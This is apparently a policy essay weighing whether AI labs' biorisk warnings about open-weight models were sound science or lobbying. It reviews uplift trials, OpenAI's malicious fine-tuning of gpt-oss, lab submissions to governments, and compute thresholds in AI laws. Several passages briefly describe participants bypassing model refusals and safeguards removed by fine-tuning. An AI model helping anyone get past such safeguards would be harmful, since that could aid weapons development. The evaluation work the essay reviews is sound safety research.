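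1a3orn's best point was that these studies could not have produced a reassuring result. If everyone in the experiment uses the model, the researchers will end up with a list of frightening answers whether the model makes an attack much easier or only provides what an attacker could find with a search engine, so they can't tell from the list which is true.

Open Philanthropy had funded SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff worked on both experiments, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the paper by Seger and colleagues. 1a3orn suggested in the post that the foundation might have paid for badly designed studies by oversight, or might have wanted something that looked enough like science to support a ban. 1a3orn thought the truth might lie in between.

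### The authors' replies

Several people involved in the research replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. One of the hackathon paper's authors agreed that an internet-only group would have made the study more rigorous, and that the paper did not show that current open-weight models increased the risk from non-experts. The author still expected future models to increase it, because models work as cheap expert tutors, and asked whether sceptics would bet on AI having almost no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next 3 to 10 years. This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks models will never help with weapons, since pharmaceutical and weapons work share many skills, but it doesn't show that attackers fail because they lack a tutor.

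A co-author of the paper by Seger and colleagues said the criticism of the biological literature was valid. Other readers pointed out that the paper did not claim existing models were too risky to publish. 1a3orn conceded giving this too little attention, but added that the paper used distant future models to argue for policies that should start soon.

A SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers often withhold their strongest evidence, because a realistic account of how a novice could make a weapon might help somebody do it. The employee admitted that secrecy also protects mistakes, since researchers can misread the examples they keep secret. 1a3orn answered that an organisation that wants laws based on secret evidence should be "above reproach" in its public reasoning and should pay trusted critics to work with it.

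The theory about funding was weaker. Commenters noted that Open Philanthropy had also paid for research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. It had also funded the institute behind a paper that 1a3orn cited as evidence that knowledge is not the main obstacle. A foundation buying a conclusion would be unlikely to pay for the opposite one. Its choice of whom to fund could still have biased the literature, as with the Washington fellowships.

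### The first controlled studies

In January 2024 RAND, an American policy research institute, and OpenAI each published a study that included a group with only internet access. OpenAI knew of no earlier comparison of this kind except RAND's. People who called for restrictions in 2023 therefore had no published experiment showing that a model helped more than the internet did. Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

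For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams play attackers and write plans. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two AI models. Judges rated the feasibility of each plan on a nine-point scale.

Plans written with a model scored an average of 0.22 points lower than plans written without one, according to AI CERTs, a training company. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 64% of the time. DailyAI reported that no team produced a workable plan. RAND concluded that using models of that generation "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

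The models in RAND's study still had their safeguards, though the teams could try to bypass them. One team that concentrated on doing so wrote the study's highest-scoring plan. One team's result is weak evidence, but its situation was the closest to that of someone using an open-weight model with the refusals removed.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each half to use only the internet and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks covering the stages of an attack. Specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

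GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. GPT-4 did not save participants any time.

The biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their result is more relevant to open-weight models. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. This may help explain why they gained less, though the biologists also knew better what to ask.

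OpenAI also reported that dangerous information was easier to find online than its staff had expected. They concluded that laboratory access and scientific training were more likely to be the bottleneck. These findings weaken the case for restricting models and support 1a3orn's point about blockers, and they came from a closed lab that could have left them out.

### What a null result can exclude

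A null result means that researchers found no difference they could distinguish from chance. A small study can produce one even when the real effect is large. Suppose 4% of people succeed at a dangerous task with the internet alone and 12% succeed with a model. The model has tripled the success rate, but with 25 people in each group, researchers should expect about one success without it and three with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

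OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. It also argued that standard statistical methods are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas in this field missing a real danger may do much more harm. This argument is reasonable, but it can be taken too far. If researchers treat every insignificant increase as a warning and dismiss every null result because the sample was small, no result can ever be reassuring, which was 1a3orn's complaint about the studies of 2023. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand how large an effect would matter and recruiting enough people to detect it, but OpenAI admitted that it did not know what size of effect would be dangerous.

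Some of the effects that people worry about are too small for any trial to detect. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers future models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its guess is that releasing such models openly would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by raising the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1%. The post calls this estimate quite uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are. Experiments can't check the death toll, but they can help establish whether a model gives amateurs significant help.

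### Testing gpt-oss before release

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to maximize gpt-oss's abilities by fine-tuning it on tasks related to creating biological threats and giving it a web browser. They call this "malicious fine-tuning".

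The modified model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" biological capability, the level at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open-weight models, but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored about as well as the larger gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

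The test was demanding in that few attackers could match OpenAI's skill and equipment for fine-tuning. But OpenAI designed the test, set the threshold and judged the result while deciding whether to release the model. The reasons for wanting outside checks on Anthropic's alarming findings also apply to these reassuring ones. The test also had no human participants, so the scores measure how well the model answers questions, not how much it would help a person.

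Comparing each new model only with existing open-weight models can also miss a large cumulative increase in capability. If ten releases in a row are each 5% more capable than the last, each looks like a marginal increase, but together they raise capability by 63%. OpenAI guarded against this by also testing gpt-oss against a fixed level of capability.

### From written tests to laboratory work

By 2025 leading models were outperforming experts on some written biology tests, including questions about planning and troubleshooting experiments. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, became a common reason for concern about novices using models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the scores may mislead because experts write the questions in the correct technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what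 to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. A written test also cannot show whether someone has the manual skill to carry out the advice.

Models do seem to help novices with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to models performed substantially better, often as well as experts or better. The models' safeguards did little to stop the novices, so such safeguards would give a closed model little advantage over an open-weight one.

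In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and got no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

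The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five people in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that their study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

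Other results were more favourable to the models. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the control group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks even when they did not finish. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, and values below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely. The estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it gives reason to doubt that models from mid-2025 made novices several times more likely to succeed.

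The records of what participants did suggest some reasons for the modest effect:

- Models often gave wrong answers when a task depended on exact DNA sequences.
- People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.
- Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.
- People with AI lost some of their faith in it over the eight weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

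In a companion study, biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed, so they greatly overestimated the benefit of AI. But the trial's designers were surprised by how many people in the internet group learned to grow cells, a skill that scientists usually learn from a mentor.

All the models in the trial were closed, but comparable open-weight models were probably free to download by early 2026, since Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones in general capability. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later models and more practised users may do better.

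### When a closed lab reports the danger

Closed labs have some of the best evidence about biological risk because they can test a model before anyone else has it, switch off its safeguards and study how customers try to misuse it. A company that says its own product could help make a weapon invites lawsuits and regulation, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

But the same warning advertises how powerful the product is and strengthens the case for rules that might burden competitors. Anthropic's 2023 findings could be accurate and still have helped its business. The company published only its conclusions, so readers had to rely on its honesty and competence while Amodei was citing the findings to Congress.

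The conflict of interest is less troubling when researchers publish their methods and unwelcome results. OpenAI did this in 2024, when it reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The trial by Hong and colleagues is a better example, because they registered their plan before it began. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong, and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although neither had authority over the design. If the industry had wanted only frightening results, it would have had little reason to fund this trial and even less to let researchers publish it.

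The trial is also a partial test of Anthropic's 2023 forecast that the danger might become real in two to three years. It took place in mid-2025, near the start of that period, and found no large benefit for novices. But Amodei's warning to Congress was broader, since he expected AI to fill in missing steps for many kinds of attacker, and more capable models appeared later in the period. The trial leaves the forecast unconfirmed for novices in mid-2025 and can't settle whether it was right about anyone else.

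### Combinations that nobody in these studies tried

The evidence is much better than it was in 2023. It now suggests that AI is a substantial help to novices on a computer and probably a modest one in the laboratory. But each experiment tested only part of the danger that people attribute to open weights:

| Study | Models | Safeguards | Internet-only group | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
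| Soice and colleagues | Mixed | Mostly in place | No | No |
| Gopal and colleagues | Open-weight | Removed in one version | No | No |
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models | In place | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Closed | Removed for biologists only | Yes | No |
| Wallace and colleagues | Open-weight | Removed | No human participants | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Closed | Classifiers off | Yes | Yes |

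None of these studies combined an open-weight model fine-tuned for biology, an internet-only comparison group and laboratory work, and none followed people through a whole project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so their participants did not have to obtain them, though OpenAI's staff suspected that laboratory access was one of the main obstacles.

The results also depend on who takes part. A trained biologist who lacks one specialist skill may be more dangerous than a beginner, and may gain more from a model. In OpenAI's study, the biologists' accuracy rose by more than three times as much as the students', though the students' version of GPT-4 could refuse requests. The laboratory trial excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, so it can't show how much AI would help experienced laboratory workers.

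## What closed labs asked governments for, on the record

Part of the accusation is that closed labs have asked governments to restrict open weights. This can be checked against their testimony, consultation responses and letters, where they have to state what they want. In their main submissions up to June 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for a general ban on publishing weights. Both asked for rules that could stop some releases, and OpenAI asked for a ban on certain Chinese models.

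The possible requests fall into three kinds:

- A ban on open release forbids developers to publish weights, at least above some level of capability.
- A shared duty, such as testing before release, binds open and closed developers alike, though open ones may find it harder to meet.
- A China measure targets Chinese firms, for instance by keeping their models out of a market or denying them chips.

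Duties that apply to both open and closed developers cause most of the disagreement. Suppose a law requires every large model to pass a test of whether it will help someone make a pathogen, and two developers have equally knowledgeable models. The closed lab's model passes because a filter keeps the tester from getting anything useful out of it. The other developer plans to publish its weights, so the tester also has to check what happens when a user deletes the filter, and the model fails. The law therefore lets one company sell its model and stops the other from publishing. That result is reasonable if the knowledge is dangerous, but if anyone could find the same knowledge in a library, the law removes a competitor without protecting anyone.

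### Licences in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

Sam Altman made the most far-reaching early request. In May 2023 he told the Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a capability threshold, with the power to revoke licences. He also said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects.

This licence would have bound OpenAI before almost anyone else and spared nearly every open-weight developer at the time. But Altman's exemption covered only small-scale work, so an open-weight developer would have lost it on reaching the threshold. Revoking a licence also achieves little once thousands of people have copies of the model, so a cautious agency might never grant one for an open release. When Ng attacked compulsory licensing that autumn, the head of a closed lab had already proposed it in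 public.

Dario Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee in July 2023, a week after Meta published Llama 2. He asked for a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models. He accepted that smaller open-source models had benefits but worried about much larger ones, because their developers could not monitor or withdraw them. He was warning legislators about open weights as a competitor, but he did not ask them to prohibit anything. Anthropic had requested testing in writing the month before, in response to an earlier NTIA consultation. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) treated external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, as a precondition for releasing advanced systems.

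In Europe, OpenAI asked for less regulation. According to documents that Time magazine published in June 2023, the company had lobbied EU officials the year before against classing general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. It argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and that the heavier duties should fall on high-risk uses. Lighter duties for general-purpose models would have helped Meta and Mistral as well as OpenAI, so this lobbying does not fit a plan to burden open-weight rivals and looks more like an ordinary wish to avoid costs. It also gives critics a reason to doubt how much regulation OpenAI wanted when Altman praised regulation in Washington.

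### The consultation on open weights

In February 2024 the NTIA asked the public what the government should do about open weights. OpenAI (2024) replied that open releases and paid access were both useful and that the best American AI ecosystem would include both, and it did not ask for a ban.

OpenAI recommended that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and, if the risk was high, put safeguards in place before releasing it. This applied whether or not they intended to publish the weights. OpenAI wanted to exempt cheaper models, arguing that an assessment could consume a substantial part of a small developer's budget and discourage competition. It presented all this as good practice and supported the US AI Safety Institute's voluntary approach, so it was not asking for a new law.

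The burden on an open-weight developer would come later, if a model turned out to be dangerous. Under its policy at the time, OpenAI would not deploy a model rated "High" risk unless safeguards brought the rating down to "Medium". A closed lab can use filters and account bans for this. OpenAI acknowledged that an open-weight developer may be unable to rely on them, and said the way to reduce the risk might then be to make society more resilient. For example, DNA suppliers might screen orders better, or operators of power and water systems might get early access to the model to strengthen their defences. An open-weight developer could wait years for others to take these steps while a closed lab sold an equally capable model. OpenAI added that the difference had limited consequences in 2024, since it did not rate even its own best models as especially risky.

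OpenAI was fairly open about its commercial interest. It quoted its reasons from 2020 for offering GPT-3 only through an API, which were that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and that it could respond to misuse more easily. It then described working with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, and said this would have been impossible if it had published the weights. If OpenAI had been trying to pass off a business decision as a safety measure, it would probably have left out the first reason.

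Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) appeared two days before OpenAI's comment. It is a website post, not a filing, but it describes what Anthropic intended to advocate. The company expected that a law would eventually require independent tests for widely deployed models. It wanted the tests to cover only the largest systems, whether open or closed. It thought the vast majority of existing systems, and perhaps all of them, were safe to release openly.

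Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about what releasing the weights of a model capable of serious misuse would require. A closed lab that discovered a misuse could block the relevant requests or check the identity of customers who wanted to fine-tune the model. A developer that published the weights would have to train the model both to refuse and to resist later fine-tuning. Anthropic called this "inherently very costly" but necessary. It may have understated the difficulty, because no developer yet has a safeguard that reliably withstands fine-tuning. Until someone invented one, the standard would have effectively banned the open release of a truly dangerous model.

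Anthropic also wrote that it was "not an impartial actor here", since it mainly sold proprietary systems, and that it lacked the legitimacy to decide what others could release. It wanted trusted third parties to define a short list of unacceptable misuses, and it warned that its own ideas about open models were prone to regulatory capture. Disclosing the conflict of interest does not remove it, but a lobbyist trying to get a protectionist rule past officials would have had no reason to point it out to them.

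The venture capital firm a16z made the accusation in the same consultation. According to Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, it urged the agency to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies that wanted to insulate themselves from competition. In the list's one-line summaries, Google asked for a rigorous assessment of benefits and risks and said that open models made it easier for organisations of all sizes to compete, while Microsoft asked for policies that would foster a "healthy and responsible" open-source ecosystem. The Open Source Initiative advocates openness, and it chose and condensed these comments, so they may have contained reservations that the summaries leave out.

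In July 2024 NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

### California's bill, and a year of asking for transparency

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in the summer of 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models that the governor vetoed that September. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author in August to oppose it, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill only if it was amended. Its main request was that the state punish developers for actual catastrophes instead of policing their precautions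 in advance. After the legislature made some of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain.

Meta and a16z also opposed the bill, partly because of its effect on open models. OpenAI therefore helped fight a bill that its open-weight rivals feared, which it would have had reason to support if it wanted regulation to burden them. OpenAI may have cared more about its own compliance costs, but then harming its rivals cannot have been a high priority. Anthropic's position is harder to interpret because it eventually gave the bill qualified support, but the amendments it requested would have lightened the burden on every developer the bill covered.

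During 2025 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency. Its July proposal applied only to developers above thresholds for measures such as computing power and annual revenue, for example $100 million in revenue. Axios (2025) quoted the company's warning that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Under the proposal, these developers would have to publish a framework for assessing and reducing serious risks, and release test results with each model. An open-weight developer can do all of this as easily as a closed lab. Anthropic also welcomed a suggestion from California's AI working group that labs disclose how they protect their models from theft, which matters much less to a developer that gives its models away.

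### DeepSeek and the White House

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for a national AI plan. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently published the weights of R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best at a much lower price. OpenAI's head of global affairs sent the company's response on 13 March (Lehane, 2025).

This OpenAI submission is the closest match on record to the request the accusers describe. Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". He proposed that "Tier 1" countries under the Biden administration's export rules (the United States and its closest allies) ban Chinese-made equipment and models "that violate user privacy and create security risks", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*.

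The proposal did not make clear whether it covered downloaded weights. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that "models" could mean DeepSeek's API, its open models or both. The difference matters for OpenAI's privacy argument, which was that Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over users' data. That is a good reason to avoid sending data to DeepSeek's servers, but it does not apply to a hospital that runs R1 on its own machines, because DeepSeek never receives the data. OpenAI also made an argument that could cover downloaded weights. It compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and warned against building critical infrastructure on models that the Chinese government could order DeepSeek to compromise. That worry might justify keeping R1 out of power stations, but it is a much weaker reason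 for banning it throughout a dozen or more countries.

Even on the broad reading, OpenAI did not ask anyone to stop American companies from publishing weights. Meta's Llama models would have stayed legal and lost a competitor. The request would have hurt DeepSeek and the businesses and researchers who wanted a cheap, capable model. OpenAI would also have benefited, which OpenAI (2025) did not mention when it introduced the submission as a defence of people's freedom to access AI.

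OpenAI also used DeepSeek to argue that training on copyrighted material should count as fair use, since Chinese developers would not respect American copyrights. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that both OpenAI and Meta, the best-known American publisher of open weights, were citing DeepSeek in support of policies they had wanted before it became well known. This opportunism makes OpenAI's security argument harder to take at face value.

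Just Security lists Anthropic and Google among the other respondents. Anthropic asked the government to keep its ability to test American and foreign models for national security threats, and to tighten chip export controls. The testing would have applied to DeepSeek's models and to Claude. The chip controls would have hurt Chinese developers, whether or not they published their weights, and the American companies that sell them chips.

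### Mandatory testing in June 2026

By June 2026 both labs wanted Congress to make testing compulsory. Neither mentioned open-weight models in its detailed proposals.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and their responses. An open-weight developer would therefore face delay, paperwork and perhaps an embarrassing report, but could still release the weights.

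OpenAI also limited its proposed security duty to "unreleased model weights", so companies would have to protect their weights from theft but could still choose to release them. Its proposal on government purchasing is less favourable to open weights. OpenAI wanted to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The evaluation would cover each system as deployed, including its safeguards, rather than the model alone. A closed lab can submit one service and sell it to every agency. An agency that ran a downloaded frontier model on its own servers might need an evaluation of that setup, and it is unclear who would pay for it. Chinese developers who declined to take part would lose the federal market.

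Anthropic asked for more in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), where its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to have their release "blocked or reversed" if they failed to meet high standards of safety. The government can ground an airliner or order Anthropic to switch off Claude, but it cannot reverse an open release. Amodei did not discuss this difference in his section on regulation, but a regulator who took the comparison seriously would have to be stricter with open releases from the start because of it.

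Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a policy framework published with the essay. Its rules would cover only developers that trained models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that earned $200 million and spent $400 million would be exempt, however capable its model. The revenue test would particularly benefit open-weight developers, since other companies can sell access to their models and keep the proceeds. A lab trying to get rid of cheap open rivals would be unlikely to propose an exemption that many of them could use.

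The exemption may not last, however. Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models became cheaper to train. Amodei's essay mentioned only a computing-power threshold, and in July he asked for tests of "all sufficiently capable models". The start-up might have to comply under either of these versions.

For developers above the thresholds, several of Anthropic's rules assume that the company controls its model:

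- An independent evaluator would judge the risk of models "as deployed", taking active safeguards into account. A closed lab would get credit for its filters, but an open-weight developer might get little or none.
- In extreme cases, the government could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. An open-weight developer could comply only on its own service.
- Developers would have to protect their weights from theft. Anthropic explained that a model is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied", which, if taken literally, counts against every open-weight model that the rules cover.

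Anthropic presented the power to block or restrict models as one of several options and suggested limits on that power. The agency might have to go to court, for example, and it would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standards. These limits would protect an open-weight developer from an official who disliked open weights, but they would not help a developer whose model passed the test only with its safeguards on.

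Amodei said he asked for more than transparency because the danger had become clear, above all when Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding security flaws. A sceptic could answer that open-weight competition had also grown. The order of events partly supports Amodei. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was a severe commercial shock to the closed labs, yet six months later Anthropic was still warning against rigid standards. It changed its position in the months after Mythos Preview. This does not rule out a commercial motive, since the two pressures overlapped in 2026.

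Both labs also called for stronger controls on chip exports, and Anthropic wanted action against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic wrote to the Senate in June accusing Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, so a crackdown would probably reduce the supply of good open-weight models. But if Alibaba copied Claude's outputs against Anthropic's wishes, Anthropic would have a grievance whether or not Alibaba published the resulting model.

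### The requests compared

| Request | Kind | Named open weights? | Same rule for closed models? | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the EU AI Act, 2022 | Lighter duties | Not the main subject | Yes | Businesses with high-risk uses |
| Altman to the Senate, May 2023 | Shared duty: licence | Yes, to spare small projects | Yes | Developers of the most capable models |
| Amodei to the Senate, July 2023 | Shared duty: tests and audits | Yes, as a growing danger | Yes | Developers of powerful models |
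| Anthropic, March 2024 | Shared duty: independent tests | Yes | Yes | Large developers; most of all, publishers of dangerous models |
| OpenAI to the NTIA, March 2024 | Shared duty: voluntary assessment | Yes | Yes | Developers of very expensive models |
| Google and Microsoft to the NTIA, 2024 (from summaries) | No restriction | Yes, favourably | Does not arise | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI on SB 1047, August 2024 | Opposition to a shared duty | Not the main subject | Yes | Nobody, if the bill failed |
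| Anthropic on SB 1047, July and August 2024 | Lighter shared duty, then qualified support | Not the main subject | Yes | Developers of very large models |
| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | China measure: ban on models | Unclear | Yes, but only for Chinese firms | DeepSeek and its users |
| Anthropic to the White House, March 2025 | Shared testing; China measure on chips | Not the main subject | Yes | Chinese developers and chip sellers |
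| OpenAI, June 2026 | Shared duty: evaluation without a veto; China measure on chips | No | Yes | Developers of the most capable models; Chinese developers |
| Anthropic and Amodei, June 2026 | Shared duty: tests that could block a release | No | Yes | Large developers, especially those publishing weights |
| Anthropic to the Senate, June 2026 | China measure: complaint about distillation | Not the main subject | Yes | Alibaba |

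The claim that closed labs asked for restrictions is therefore true in a limited sense. Anthropic has asked for rules that would let a government block an open release, and its requests have become firmer over time. OpenAI proposed licences in 2023, but by 2026 it had settled on evaluations that could not stop a release. Its most restrictive request was aimed at Chinese companies. People who accuse "the labs" of wanting open weights banned are combining Anthropic's testing rules with OpenAI's proposal about DeepSeek, but neither company made both requests.

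### What lobbying disclosures leave out

Companies that lobby the US federal government have to report their spending every quarter. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) give these figures:

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |
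| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |

The closed labs' spending on lobbying has grown quickly. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000. But in the first quarter of 2026, Meta still spent about 2.7 times as much as the two combined. LeCun was working for Meta in 2023 when he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying", though the 2025 and 2026 figures cannot show who was lobbying more then.

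None of these totals shows how much a company spent lobbying on open weights. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its technology, and the topics it reported for early 2026 included military procurement and "acceptable use policy". In the second quarter it listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. OpenAI's list included copyright, cloud computing and cybersecurity. Discussions of open weights could fall under any of these topics, but the lists don't show whether any took place.

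The law also does not require a company to report which side it took. The forms list the issues and bills, the chambers of Congress and agencies that lobbyists contacted, and the amount spent. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls in early 2026. Their public statements, not the forms, show that Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China and Nvidia wants to sell them there. Two companies could likewise report lobbying on the same AI bill even if one wanted it to exempt open-weight models and the other wanted it to include them.

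Other contacts leave even less of a record. In spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about their new models' hacking abilities. A committee aide told Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*) that the briefings also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with congressional committees that week and one with the White House, and Anthropic described its own as part of regular contact. Legislators need to hear about these abilities from the companies that discovered them. But the companies also had an interest in how Congress treated Chinese open-weight developers, and the public cannot check whether they made requests in the briefings that they had not made in writing.

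## What the rules required of open-weight developers

The text of a bill shows whom it would have burdened, though lobbying disclosures don't reveal which side a company took on it. Between 2023 and 2026 the US government, the European Union and three American states wrote rules for the most powerful AI models. Leaving aside measures aimed at Chinese developers, none of the rules that took effect bans publishing weights. The American rules apply only from a training-compute threshold that the best-known open-weight models of 2024 did not reach. California's SB 1047 came closest to what the accusers feared, but the governor vetoed it.

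The thresholds in these rules count FLOP, the single arithmetic operations that a computer performs during training:

| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | Treatment of open weights | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences) | No exemption | Report training plans, protection of weights and safety tests to the government |
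| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | All general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Exempt from some paperwork, but not above the threshold | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | No exemption | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, tests and audits; no release at unreasonable risk |
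| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | No exemption | Published safety framework, report with each release, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | As in California | No exemption, except for university research | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
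| Illinois SB 315 | Phased in during 2027 and 2028 | As in California | No exemption | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |

President Biden's executive order required developers only to report. An open-weight developer above the order's threshold would have had to tell the government how it was protecting its weights, and could have answered that it planned to publish them. The order also commissioned the NTIA's 2024 report, which did not call for restrictions on publishing weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

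### Which models cross the thresholds

The usual estimate of a model's training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only that active fraction counts. Two well-known open-weight models of 2024 show how the sum works:

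- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the compute that triggers Europe's extra duties, but that is 38% of the American threshold. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens for any of the American rules to apply. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the American one.

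These figures count against the accusation. DeepSeek alarmed the closed labs because it produced a competitive model with less than a tenth of Llama's compute. Someone who wanted to suppress such rivals would not have chosen a test based on training compute, because it misses models trained with little compute. People worried about safety would also object to that gap, since those models can still be dangerous.

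But these figures describe models from 2024. A fixed threshold catches more models each year as developers buy more computing power, so a developer that was exempt then may not stay exempt. The law can also change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year, and the legislature wrote in the act that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws.

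### The European exemption

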